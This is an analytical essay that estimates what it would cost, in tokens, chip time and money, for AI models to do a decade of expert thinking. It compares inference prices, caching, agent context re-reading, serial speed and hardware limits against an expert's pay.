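# Could fast AI do a decade of expert thinking at modest cost?

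## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and practice problems through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting its internal numbers until the output improves. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money. Using the finished model to answer questions, write code or reason through a problem is called inference. An hour of inference costs little compared with an expert's hourly pay, and the model writes faster than a person could.

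Some people conclude from this that if an hour of machine reasoning is cheap and quick, AI should be able to do a decade of expert thinking in days or weeks, for about the price of a car. Companies, universities and governments would then buy it instead of hiring the people who do that thinking now.

Ten years at 2,000 working hours a year is 20,000 hours of one expert's reasoning. An expert who costs an employer $240,000 to $300,000 a year, including overheads, costs $120 to $150 an hour, so the decade costs $2.4 million to $3.0 million. The hourly rate is an assumption, probably too high for a university researcher and too low for a partner in a law firm. A $40,000 car costs a sixtieth of the lower total, so for AI to do the decade's work at that price, the AI equivalent of an expert's hour would have to cost about $2, with all costs included.

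The time requirement is easier to meet. A model can run continuously, so 20,000 hours of work would take one copy 833 days at human speed, 83 days at ten times that speed, and a little over eight days at a hundred times.

The step from cheap hours to a cheap decade rests on five premises:

1. A developer trains a model once and can then run it many times.
2. An hour of its thinking costs far less than an expert's hour.
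3. It thinks faster than a person.
4. Its hours add up to what an expert achieves in ten years, and not just to 20,000 separate one-hour jobs.
5. Buyers would therefore use it in place of experts.

Few people dispute that a developer can copy software, but it is much less clear whether the copies' combined hours would equal a decade of one expert's thinking. A tax adviser who answers 20,000 questions, at an hour each, has done ten years of work, but no answer depended on the one before. A mathematician who spends ten years on one conjecture uses in year eight what she learned from a failure in year three. A model could match the tax adviser hour for hour and still make no progress on the conjecture, however cheap and fast it was.

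### Who has made the claim

The idea is older than language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994), an economist, imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, an "upload", on a computer. An upload needs no childhood or schooling. Hanson argued that if even a few uploaded contract lawyers are willing to copy themselves, they will keep doing so until the wage for contract law falls to about the least any of them would accept. He also thought that a much faster mind may not repay the cost of its faster hardware at first, while most colleagues are ordinary humans and most physical processes run at a human pace.

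In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) argued that once the first human-level artificial intelligence exists, the marginal cost of another is close to zero, "apart from hardware requirements". He also suggested that within fourteen years of reaching human level, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, which gives seven doublings in fourteen years, a factor of 128. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers far higher speeds. In a passage reproduced in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, a brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. At ten thousand times human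 speed, 20,000 hours of thought would take two hours.

An emulated physicist who lives through ten subjective years does roughly what the physicist would have done in ten years with the same books and instruments, because it is the same mind running faster. Language models come with no such guarantee. Their skills differ from a person's in odd ways, and producing text quickly and cheaply doesn't ensure that later hours of work build on earlier ones. The argument about speed carries over fairly well from emulations to language models, but the claim that the hours add up to years of expert thinking needs separate support.

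By 2023 forecasters were estimating the words per minute and human-equivalent years of labour of the language models they expected in 2030. The best-known recent version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he described a "powerful AI" smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own. He wrote that the chips used to train it could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Because his definition includes the ability to finish tasks that take weeks, he assumes, rather than argues, that hours of AI work can combine into at least weeks' worth of progress on a single task.

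Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and asked readers to picture 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. His speed figure varies within the essay. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, while a later sentence describes systems that operate "hundreds of times faster" and ends with ten machine actions for every human one. A decade of thought would take nearly three months at ten times human speed and under three days at three hundred times. Amodei's company sells machine reasoning by the unit, which is a good reason to look for other people's measurements.

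### One training bill, many users

Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before the first customer arrives, and it stays the same whether the model then works for one hour or a billion. The marginal cost is what one more hour of work adds: chip time and electricity, mostly. The average cost is the whole bill divided by all the hours. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 an hour to run (round numbers, for easy division):

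| Hours of work sold | Training cost per hour | Running cost per hour | Average cost per hour | Average cost of 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | $100 | $2 | $102 | $2.04 million |
| 100 million | $10 | $2 | $12 | $240,000 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 | $3 | $60,000 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $2 | $2.10 | $42,000 |

If the developer sells ten million hours of AI work, a decade of it costs barely less than a decade of an expert's work. The price falls to that of a car only when the developer sells ten billion hours, as much as five million people work in a year. A buyer can get a decade of AI work at close to marginal cost if a great many other buyers share the training cost, or if investors cover it.

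Hanson made much the same calculation in an interview with Gizmodo. He said that once factories can make computers for emulated minds quickly, pay in any occupation falls to the sum of three items: the cost of renting and maintaining the hardware, one copy's share of the cost of teaching the skill, and a margin just large enough to attract a second competent rival. A seller without a competitor has no need to pass on the low cost, and in 1994 Hanson expected sellers to charge well above marginal cost to recover the large upfront cost of training.

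Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Compute here means the chips, data centres and power for training models and for running them. A year earlier, the company had spent $2.33 billion against revenue of $1.16 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the same spending as a share of revenue, which fell from 201% to 55%. Spreading a fixed cost over more customers would produce that fall, but so would higher prices or lower running costs. The total also combines training with customers' use, so no marginal cost can be worked out from it. "Trains once" is a simplification too, since a developer whose rivals keep releasing better models has to train again.

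Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has studied the consequences of what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI models. Although nobody could justify spending a billion dollars on one person's education, a developer can justify spending it on training a model because every copy starts with the result. By Epoch's figures, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for this work), and running one instance takes a few dozen. The chips that trained a model could therefore run something like a thousand instances at once, and each instance can serve many requests at the same time.

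Other estimates of the number of copies are far higher. Amodei's millions of instances assume the clusters he projected for about 2027. The Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* estimates that the compute used to develop a hypothetical first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That estimate assumes that such a system takes vastly more compute to develop than to run, so it is not a count for any existing model.

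Epoch also argues that copying is only half of the gain. It models output as a function f(T, I) of the compute T used to train a model and the compute I used to run it, and makes two assumptions. The first is that, with training fixed, doubling the running compute doubles the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I. The second is that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Dividing T by some factor x and multiplying I by xᶜ leaves output unchanged, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xᶜ). Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · Tᶜ), which by the first assumption is proportional to I · Tᶜ. Epoch earlier estimated c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer who doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output from twice the chips, so each unit of work takes half as much compute as before.

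Epoch notes that the trade usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, and that any product needs some minimum of computation. It also leaves out the effect of rising output on prices, which would reduce the gain.

For a decade of thought, the assumption to check is that doubling the compute used to run the AI doubles its output. This is reasonable for translating pages or answering emails, but a second copy may add very little to work on one long proof, in which case the formula does not apply.

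The price of an hour of machine work also depends on how developers divide compute between training a model and running it. They can get better answers from the same model by having it write out its intermediate steps, or by having it produce many attempts and keeping the best after a check. Both methods save on training but make the model more expensive to run, so the cheapest hour of a model's work may not be its best.

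### Fast copies and many copies

Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and many customers pay by the token. Serial speed is the rate at which one copy of a model produces tokens. Amodei based his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed on 2024 systems that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens a second. He was comparing this with how fast people read and write. People think faster than they type, so the model's lead over silent thought must be smaller than its lead over writing. Amodei added that bigger models tend to run slower and better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

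The other way to go faster is to run many copies in parallel. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that software can be copied freely but somebody has to pay for the hardware. Running 20,000 copies for an hour costs about as much as running one copy for 20,000 hours, so working in parallel finishes the job sooner without changing the total cost much.

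How much sooner the work is finished depends on the job. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. But 20,000 copies of an AI can summarise 20,000 court rulings in the time one copy takes to summarise one. If each step depends on the one before, only serial speed helps.

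Amodei leans optimistic about biology. He thinks many, perhaps most, of its major discoveries do not depend on one another, so teams of AI copies could pursue them at once. But any one project might still consist of years of steps that have to come in order.

### From cheap work to fewer experts

Even if AI can quickly and cheaply do hours of work that add up to a decade of expert thinking, buyers may not drop their experts, because cheap machine work can make the people who direct and check it more valuable. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models both this effect and the replacement of workers by machines. At first, expensive machines take over only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise along with computer productivity. Later, when computers do most jobs, replacement can outweigh the gain from working with machines, and wages fall. The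 claim about the decade holds only if the later stage has been reached, at least for the kind of expert in question.

Those who reject the claim mostly give one of three replies. The first is that cost rises with difficulty, so the price of an hour of machine work on easy tasks is a poor guide to the price on hard ones. The second is that experiments, data and other people, rather than thinking, limit the pace of much expert work, as Amodei partly grants. The third is that compute is scarce, so the price of a decade of thinking for one buyer would not hold if a million buyers wanted the same.

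Anthropic's filing gives the last reply some support. The company must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Its agreements for chips, computing power and data centres, some of them conditional, total up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, expects even that to fall short: "They will need more" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

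## Arithmetic: what ten years of thinking would cost to run

The most direct way to price a decade of thought is to count how many tokens it would fill. That takes an estimate of how fast an expert thinks in words. A 2023 forecast of the language models of 2030 used 380 words a minute, a figure from the psychologist Rodney Korba's research on inner speech. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses the same number. At 1.33 tokens to the word:

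- 380 × 1.33 = about 505 tokens a minute, or 8.4 a second
- 505 × 60 = about 30,300 tokens an hour
- 30,300 × 20,000 = about 606 million tokens a decade

Vendors charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. At $20 per million output tokens, a decade of thinking costs about $12,000.

Some list prices in November 2026 are above $20 per million output tokens and others are below it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40. A decade of output would cost $30,300 from Astra, $24,300 from Fable 5.2 and $6,100 from Sol, all less than the $40,000 car.

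### How many words are in an hour of thought

The 380 figure is less certain than it looks because it counts the clipped phrases that run through people's heads, which Korba distinguished from the full sentences they stand for. Written out in full, the same thoughts would run to about 4,200 words a minute. A model that had to spell everything out would need 6.7 billion tokens for the decade, which would cost $134,000 at $20 per million.

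Measuring thought in bits gives a lower estimate. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. One of their examples is a skilled typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. At one bit per character, 380 words a minute would be about 32 bits a second, three times their figure. If 10 bits a second is the better measure, an expert's decade of thinking comes to 192 million tokens, which would cost $3,800 at $20 per million.

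The number of tokens per word also varies between models. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, Anthropic's newer method of splitting text into tokens produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text. If Fable 5.2 uses the same method, its bill rises from $24,300 to $31,500.

### What an agent pays to re-read its own work

The calculation so far assumes the model only writes, but an expert also opens files, runs programs and looks things up. Developers get a model to do this by running it as an agent, which writes a little, calls a tool, gets the result and continues. Each step is a new request, and the model retains nothing from the previous one. The agent's software therefore has to resend the whole context, including the instructions, documents and earlier reasoning, and vendors charge for the model to read it each time.

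Suppose that an agent writes N tokens in total, w of them per call, and re-reads a context of C tokens on each call. It makes N/w calls and re-reads N × C/w tokens, so

cost = N × (output price + reading price × C/w).

The agent writes 606 million tokens at 1,000 per call, which takes about 606,000 calls. It re-reads a context of 100,000 tokens on each call, or about 61 billion tokens in total, 100 times as many as it writes. At $4 per million tokens, re-reading costs about $240,000, twenty times the $12,000 for writing.

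Vendors discount re-reading, though. When a model first reads a text, the chips compute a large set of intermediate values, which the vendor can store in a cache and reuse on the next call. Anthropic by default charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, which would cut the $4 to $0.40 and the re-reading bill to about $24,000. The discount is larger on some models, such as Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens but only $0.20 per million cached ones.

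There is also a fee for adding each new stretch of text to the cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times its input price to keep text for half an hour, and Anthropic charges the same multiple for five minutes on most of its models. The figures below assume that this multiple also applies to Fable 5.2.

| Model | Writing 606 million tokens | Re-reading 61 billion from cache | Storing new text | Total | Total with no cache |
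| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $30,300 | $60,600 | $7,600 | $98,600 | $637,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $24,300 | $12,100 | $6,100 | $42,500 | $509,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $6,100 | $6,100 | $1,500 | $13,600 | $127,000 |

Ten years of thinking costs almost exactly as much as the car on Fable 5.2, and about two and a half times as much as the car on Astra. Both are far below the $2.4 million to $3.0 million for a decade of the expert's pay. An agent running on Astra could use 24 times as many tokens before its cost reached the lower end of that range.

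The cached price is reasonable to use. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, a benchmark of how well chips run agents, describes agents' requests as having "extremely high prefix reuse", meaning that most of each request repeats the one before. But if an agent pauses for longer than the cache lasts, or rewrites the start of its context, the next read costs full price. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

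| Change to the calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $42,500 | $98,600 |
| Expert thinks at 120 words a minute | $13,400 | $31,100 |
| Expert thinks at 4,200 words a minute | $469,000 | $1.09 million |
| Context of 25,000 tokens | $33,400 | $53,100 |
| Agent writes only 200 tokens per call | $91,000 | $341,000 |
| 5% of re-reading at full input price | $66,100 | $126,000 |
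| No cache at all | $509,000 | $637,000 |

Most of these changes move the total by less than a factor of four. The exceptions are thinking speed and losing the cache. If both raise the cost, Astra's bill reaches about $7 million, more than twice the expert's. Very long contexts are also expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the price for input and cached text in requests of more than 272,000 input tokens, so an agent with a context of 300,000 tokens would spend about $364,000 on re-reading alone.

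Real agents use similar numbers of tokens. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran agents for eight hours at a time on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The blogger caseymilkweed quotes METR's averages in *Compute as People*: about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per run, for about $123, against $1,855 for a human expert. Over 20,000 hours, that is 72.5 billion input tokens and 1.25 billion output tokens. The input is close to the 61 billion above, and the output is double the earlier figure. The agents' decade would cost $307,500 and the humans' $4.6 million. METR thought that better use of caching could make the runs much cheaper, and at Fable 5.2's prices, with every read from the cache, the same tokens would cost about $64,000. These figures don't measure whether an agent achieved as much in eight hours as an expert did.

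List prices include the vendor's margin, so the chips may cost less than these totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large model with freely available weights, writes about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. Epoch checked its calculations against 111 benchmark runs. At that speed, the rack would write the decade's 606 million tokens in 25 minutes. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, it would be about 40 times slower and need about 17 hours, or 1,200 chip-hours. That comes to $6,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, and reusing cached text between requests, which Epoch's estimate leaves out, could reduce it. Kimi K2.6 is weaker than Astra or Fable 5.2, though, and Epoch guesses that leading closed models are larger, so their chip costs are probably higher.

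### Pricing a brain instead of its words

Another route skips words altogether and asks how much computing a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked through several ways of estimating this. One of them gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. It starts from the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and multiplies three quantities:

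- the number of synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵;
- how often a signal crosses each one, 0.1 to 1 times a second;
- the operations needed to reproduce the effect of one crossing, 1 to 100.

The synapse count and the signalling rate each widen the range by a factor of ten, and the last quantity widens it by a factor of a hundred. That quantity is the hardest to settle because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the detail inside a synapse matters to what the brain computes.

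The table converts this into dollars using Nvidia's H100, the chip that most estimates use as a unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Rental rates vary a lot between providers and contracts, and the table uses $3 an hour.

| Operations a second | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Cost of 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
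| 10¹³ | 0.005 | $0.015 | $300 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5 | $1.50 | $30,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 | $150 | $3.0 million |

The estimates range from the price of a phone to the expert's full pay. The middle value is again about the price of a car, but that is partly luck, since the method gives no reason to favour the middle. The dollar figures also assume that the chips run at peak speed. Epoch assumes that they reach only 5% to 30% of peak when running language models, which would multiply every cost in the table by 3 to 20. Costs would also rise with a higher rental price, and caseymilkweed's calculations imply about $12 an hour for an H100 on Amazon's cloud, four times the rate used here.

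Carlsmith estimated the hardware a machine would need to match the brain's abilities if it also had the right software. Nobody has written that software, so the table's prices aren't for anything a buyer can rent, and they are mainly useful as a check on the token route. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 8.4 tokens a second, that is 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range and hundreds of times below the middle. Either language models need much less computing than a brain to do the same thinking, or 8.4 tokens represent less thinking than an expert does in a second.

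### The training overhang

The 2023 forecast that used the 380-word figure also estimated how much thinking a developer could get by running a model on the compute that trained it. It called the ratio of training compute to running compute the "training overhang". Its example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same compute could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking at human speed, or nearly 1,500 of the 20,000-hour working decades used here.

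The ratio is so large because training processes a huge amount of text. For each token, the chips run the model once and then do about twice that much work to adjust it, so the overhang is about three times the number of tokens in the training data.

The forecast then projected the ratio to 2030, when the largest training runs were projected to use about 10²⁸ operations, some 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best way to use more training compute is to increase the size of the model and the amount of text together, each as the square root of the compute. The overhang grows in proportion to the text, so it rises about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than the law implies it should have been for its training compute, and correcting for this brings the total to 2.5 million years. The forecast lowered this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers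 may run short of good text, and gave a likely range of 0.4 million to 10 million.

This gives a third way to price the decade, because using the overhang takes as much chip time as training did. If the 2030 model cost $1 billion to train, as in the previous section's example, 1.8 million years of thought would cost another $1 billion. That is nearly 800,000 decades at about $1,300 each, or between $230 and $5,700 across the forecast's range. These figures leave out re-reading and the fact that chips work less efficiently when writing one token after another than in training.

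A larger model costs more to run, and a model good enough to replace an expert may be much larger than today's. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens. If an expert-level model took 300 times as much compute to train, and its running cost rose in proportion, the price would be $18,000 per million tokens and the decade of thinking would cost $10.9 million. Under the Chinchilla law, running cost rises only with the square root of training compute, or about 17-fold, and the decade would cost about $630,000. Astra, at $50 per million, is cheaper than GPT-4 was, so better models haven't been getting more expensive per token, though the cost of completing a hard task has changed differently from the cost of a token.

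### How many thinkers today's chips could run

How far a shortage of compute would upset these prices depends on how many thinkers the existing chips can run, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 covers that too. It took all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that they did nothing else:

| Input tokens per 1,000 written | Output tokens a second, all chips | Thinkers at 8.4 tokens a second |
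| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 710 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million |

These thinkers run nonstop, so each works more than four times as many hours a year as a person with a full-time job. Even with the longest inputs, the chips could generate a million decades of thought, about 600 trillion tokens, in two weeks.

But the chips are already in use. Epoch estimated that demand in spring 2026 was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and that it was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. Capacity for agents' work may now be catching up with demand a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, in November 2026, puts growth in that capacity at 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

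GPT-5's output equals the work of far fewer people when measured by the tokens it needs to finish a task than by the speed of human thought. In October 2025 Epoch used reports of OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on METR software tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens each. By that measure it was doing the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

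The same correction lowers the worker counts in the table above and changes the cost of the decade. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, the Blackwell chips could run 22 million to 216 million AI workers with inputs of 25,000 tokens, but only 2 million to 18 million with inputs of 128,000. Epoch put the cost of one of these hour-long tasks at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer. A decade of work, or 20,000 such tasks, would cost $20,000 to $200,000 with GPT-5.

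caseymilkweed's estimate is lower again. From METR's results the blogger reckoned that about $6 of model use replaces an hour of expert work, on tasks the models can already do. At $12 an hour for an H100, that is half an hour of chip time. The world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. If chips rent for $3 an hour instead, $6 buys two hours of chip time, and the same stock runs only 2 million workers.

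Comparing chips with the brain's computing power gives little help here. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, or about 3 × 10²² operations a second. Dividing that by Carlsmith's range for the brain gives between 300,000 and 3 billion brains, with 30 million in the middle. Some of those chips were not yet running, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them on delivery. For OpenAI alone, Epoch's version of this method, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, gave about 100,000 workers. Epoch says this is 500 times fewer than its other estimate of 7 million, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 70.

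### Is a token a moment of thought?

Under most of the assumptions above, a decade's worth of tokens from existing models costs between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars, while the expert costs millions. The running cost therefore does not rule out the claim. The doubtful step is treating a token of text as equivalent to a corresponding amount of an expert's thinking.

Models differ in how many tokens they need to perform equally well. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on a composite set of tests at their highest settings, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. Because models can differ by a factor of three, a conversion from model tokens to human thinking can't be very exact. The error could go either way. Models tend to be wordy, so each word may accomplish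 less than a person's. But some of what they write is finished code or referenced argument, which would take a person much longer to write out than to think through.

The 2023 forecast listed three obstacles to treating its millions of years of work as ordinary labour, and each affects the cost of running a decade of thinking.

A model is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there are hours of expert work it can't replace at any price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

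Collecting data from experiments adds time and expense beyond running the model. The 606 million tokens don't include the reagents a biologist uses over a decade or the time cells take to grow. Mathematics involves almost none of this expense or waiting, and computers can check many proofs, which is why the forecast predicted that models would do especially well there.

In 2023 models could write only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. The forecast's guess was that by 2030 they would manage several days' worth of human work before somebody had to reset or redirect them. If an expert paid $120 an hour spends one hour steering the model after every three working days' worth of work it completes, the steering takes about 830 hours over the decade and costs about $100,000, more than twice the cost of Fable 5.2's tokens.

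GPT-6 Astra can write 128,000 tokens in one response, about four hours of thinking at 380 words a minute. Its context window holds about a million tokens, or roughly 35 hours of thinking, so a decade of thought would fill it about 580 times. An agent working on one problem for the whole decade would have to keep replacing its earlier reasoning with notes. In year eight, it could use a failure from year three only if the notes had kept what mattered about it.

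## Speed measurements: how fast models think and what speed costs

In 2023 GPT-4 wrote almost exactly 8.4 tokens a second, the speed of a person thinking at 380 words a minute. The forecast that reported this measurement included a guess that models would be five times faster than people by 2030. Some leading models are already faster than that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens a second, about six times human speed, with a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast.

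Specialised chips reach much higher speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service running GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Across all hardware, the fastest models tend to be less capable. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2 fastest, at 939 tokens a second. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that also runs on Cerebras chips, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

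The last column below is the time one copy would need to write the decade's 606 million tokens, one after another, without stopping.

| Thinker | Tokens a second | Multiple of human speed | Time for the decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, working nonstop | 8.4 | 1 | 833 days |
| Round figure for a leading model | 50 | 6 | 140 days |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 16 | 53 days |
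| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 | 9 days |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 112 | 7.5 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | about 120 | 7 days |

The standard service is slower than Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, Anthropic's fast mode is within it, and Cerebras chips get close to the top. The "up to" figure is a vendor's peak speed, so a long run would probably average less.

All of these multiples depend on the 380-word figure. If the right comparison is thought written out in full, at 4,200 words a minute, a person thinks at 93 tokens a second. At its standard speed, Opus 5 would then be slower than a person and would take about four years to do the decade of thinking.

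Buyers can also get answers sooner by having the model reason less. Cerebras' *The Economics of AI Reasoning* (2026) estimates that turning reasoning off makes a model about seven times faster and lowers its performance by roughly 20%. That may be acceptable for a task like finding a file, but a buyer who wants a decade of expert thought needs the reasoning.

### Why faster tokens cost more

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (its internal numbers) from memory and do arithmetic with them. The reading takes the same time whether the chip serves one user or three hundred, but the arithmetic grows with every user. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, writing one token for each request per pass.

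Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest version of this, with one chip and short requests. Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each on an Nvidia H100 that rents for $2 an hour. At the chip's peak speeds:

- Reading 70 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes a second takes 21 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 47 tokens a second.
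- The arithmetic for one user's token takes 0.07 milliseconds.
- With one user, the chip does arithmetic 0.3% of the time and a million tokens cost about $12.
- With 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user still gets 47 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about 4 cents.

Beyond 300 users, each user's tokens arrive more slowly and the cost per token stops falling. Real servers achieve much of the 300-fold saving, but not all of it. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier test on medical models in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Most of the saving comes below about five simultaneous requests.

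To exceed 47 tokens a second, a provider has to split the model across several chips so that each reads only part of it. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and the data they exchange grows with batch size. A fast service therefore serves fewer users at a time and leaves more of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Long contexts make this worse. For every token it writes, the model also has to read the stored values for that user's whole context, and users can't share those. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, with a 100,000-token context, the length assumed for the agent in the previous section. Each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes, which costs about $6 per million tokens in chip time however many users share the machine. DeepSeek-V3, which is designed to store less per token, reads about a sixth as much.

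### How far money can buy speed

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out a rule under which speed should be fairly cheap. Most of a model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and multiplying two n by n grids takes about n³ operations on only n² numbers. If a provider halves the job along each of its three dimensions, it gets eight blocks, one for each of eight chips. The total arithmetic stays the same, and the total data the chips must load and exchange only doubles. Each chip therefore handles a quarter as much data as a single chip would, so each token takes a quarter of the time. Using eight chips for a quarter as long doubles the chip time per token.

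Under the rule, for any factor k, running a model on k³ times as many chips makes it k² times as fast and multiplies the cost per token by k. With k = 5, a model that thinks at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed. The decade of thinking would take under seven days instead of 167, and the writing bill would rise from $12,000 to $60,000.

Erdil asks why, if the rule is right, providers don't serve models much faster than they do. His answer is delay in the network. The rule counts how much data the chips exchange but leaves out the time a message takes to arrive, however short it is. More chips mean more messages. In a simple version of his model,

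time per token = 2a(√N − 1) + R/N

where N is the number of chips, R is the time one chip would take to read the whole model, and a is the message delay built up over one pass through the model. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, R is 42 milliseconds and a is 0.32. One chip, if the model fitted on it, would write 24 tokens a second and 26 chips would write about 235. A hundred chips would manage only about 160, because the extra messages take longer than the extra chips save. There is a top speed that no budget can exceed on that hardware.

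Erdil's full model also covers long contexts, limited network capacity and speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. If the large model accepts each draft token with 80% probability, this roughly doubles the speed of the largest Llama model for about the same cost per token. With that included, on H100s at $2 an hour, he gets:

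| Model | Best-value speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens at that speed | Top speed at any cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 61 | $4.53 | 106 |

The top speed for each of the four models is at most twice its best-value speed, while Steinhardt's rule with k = 5 predicts 25 times. None of them reaches 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens a second, on these chips.

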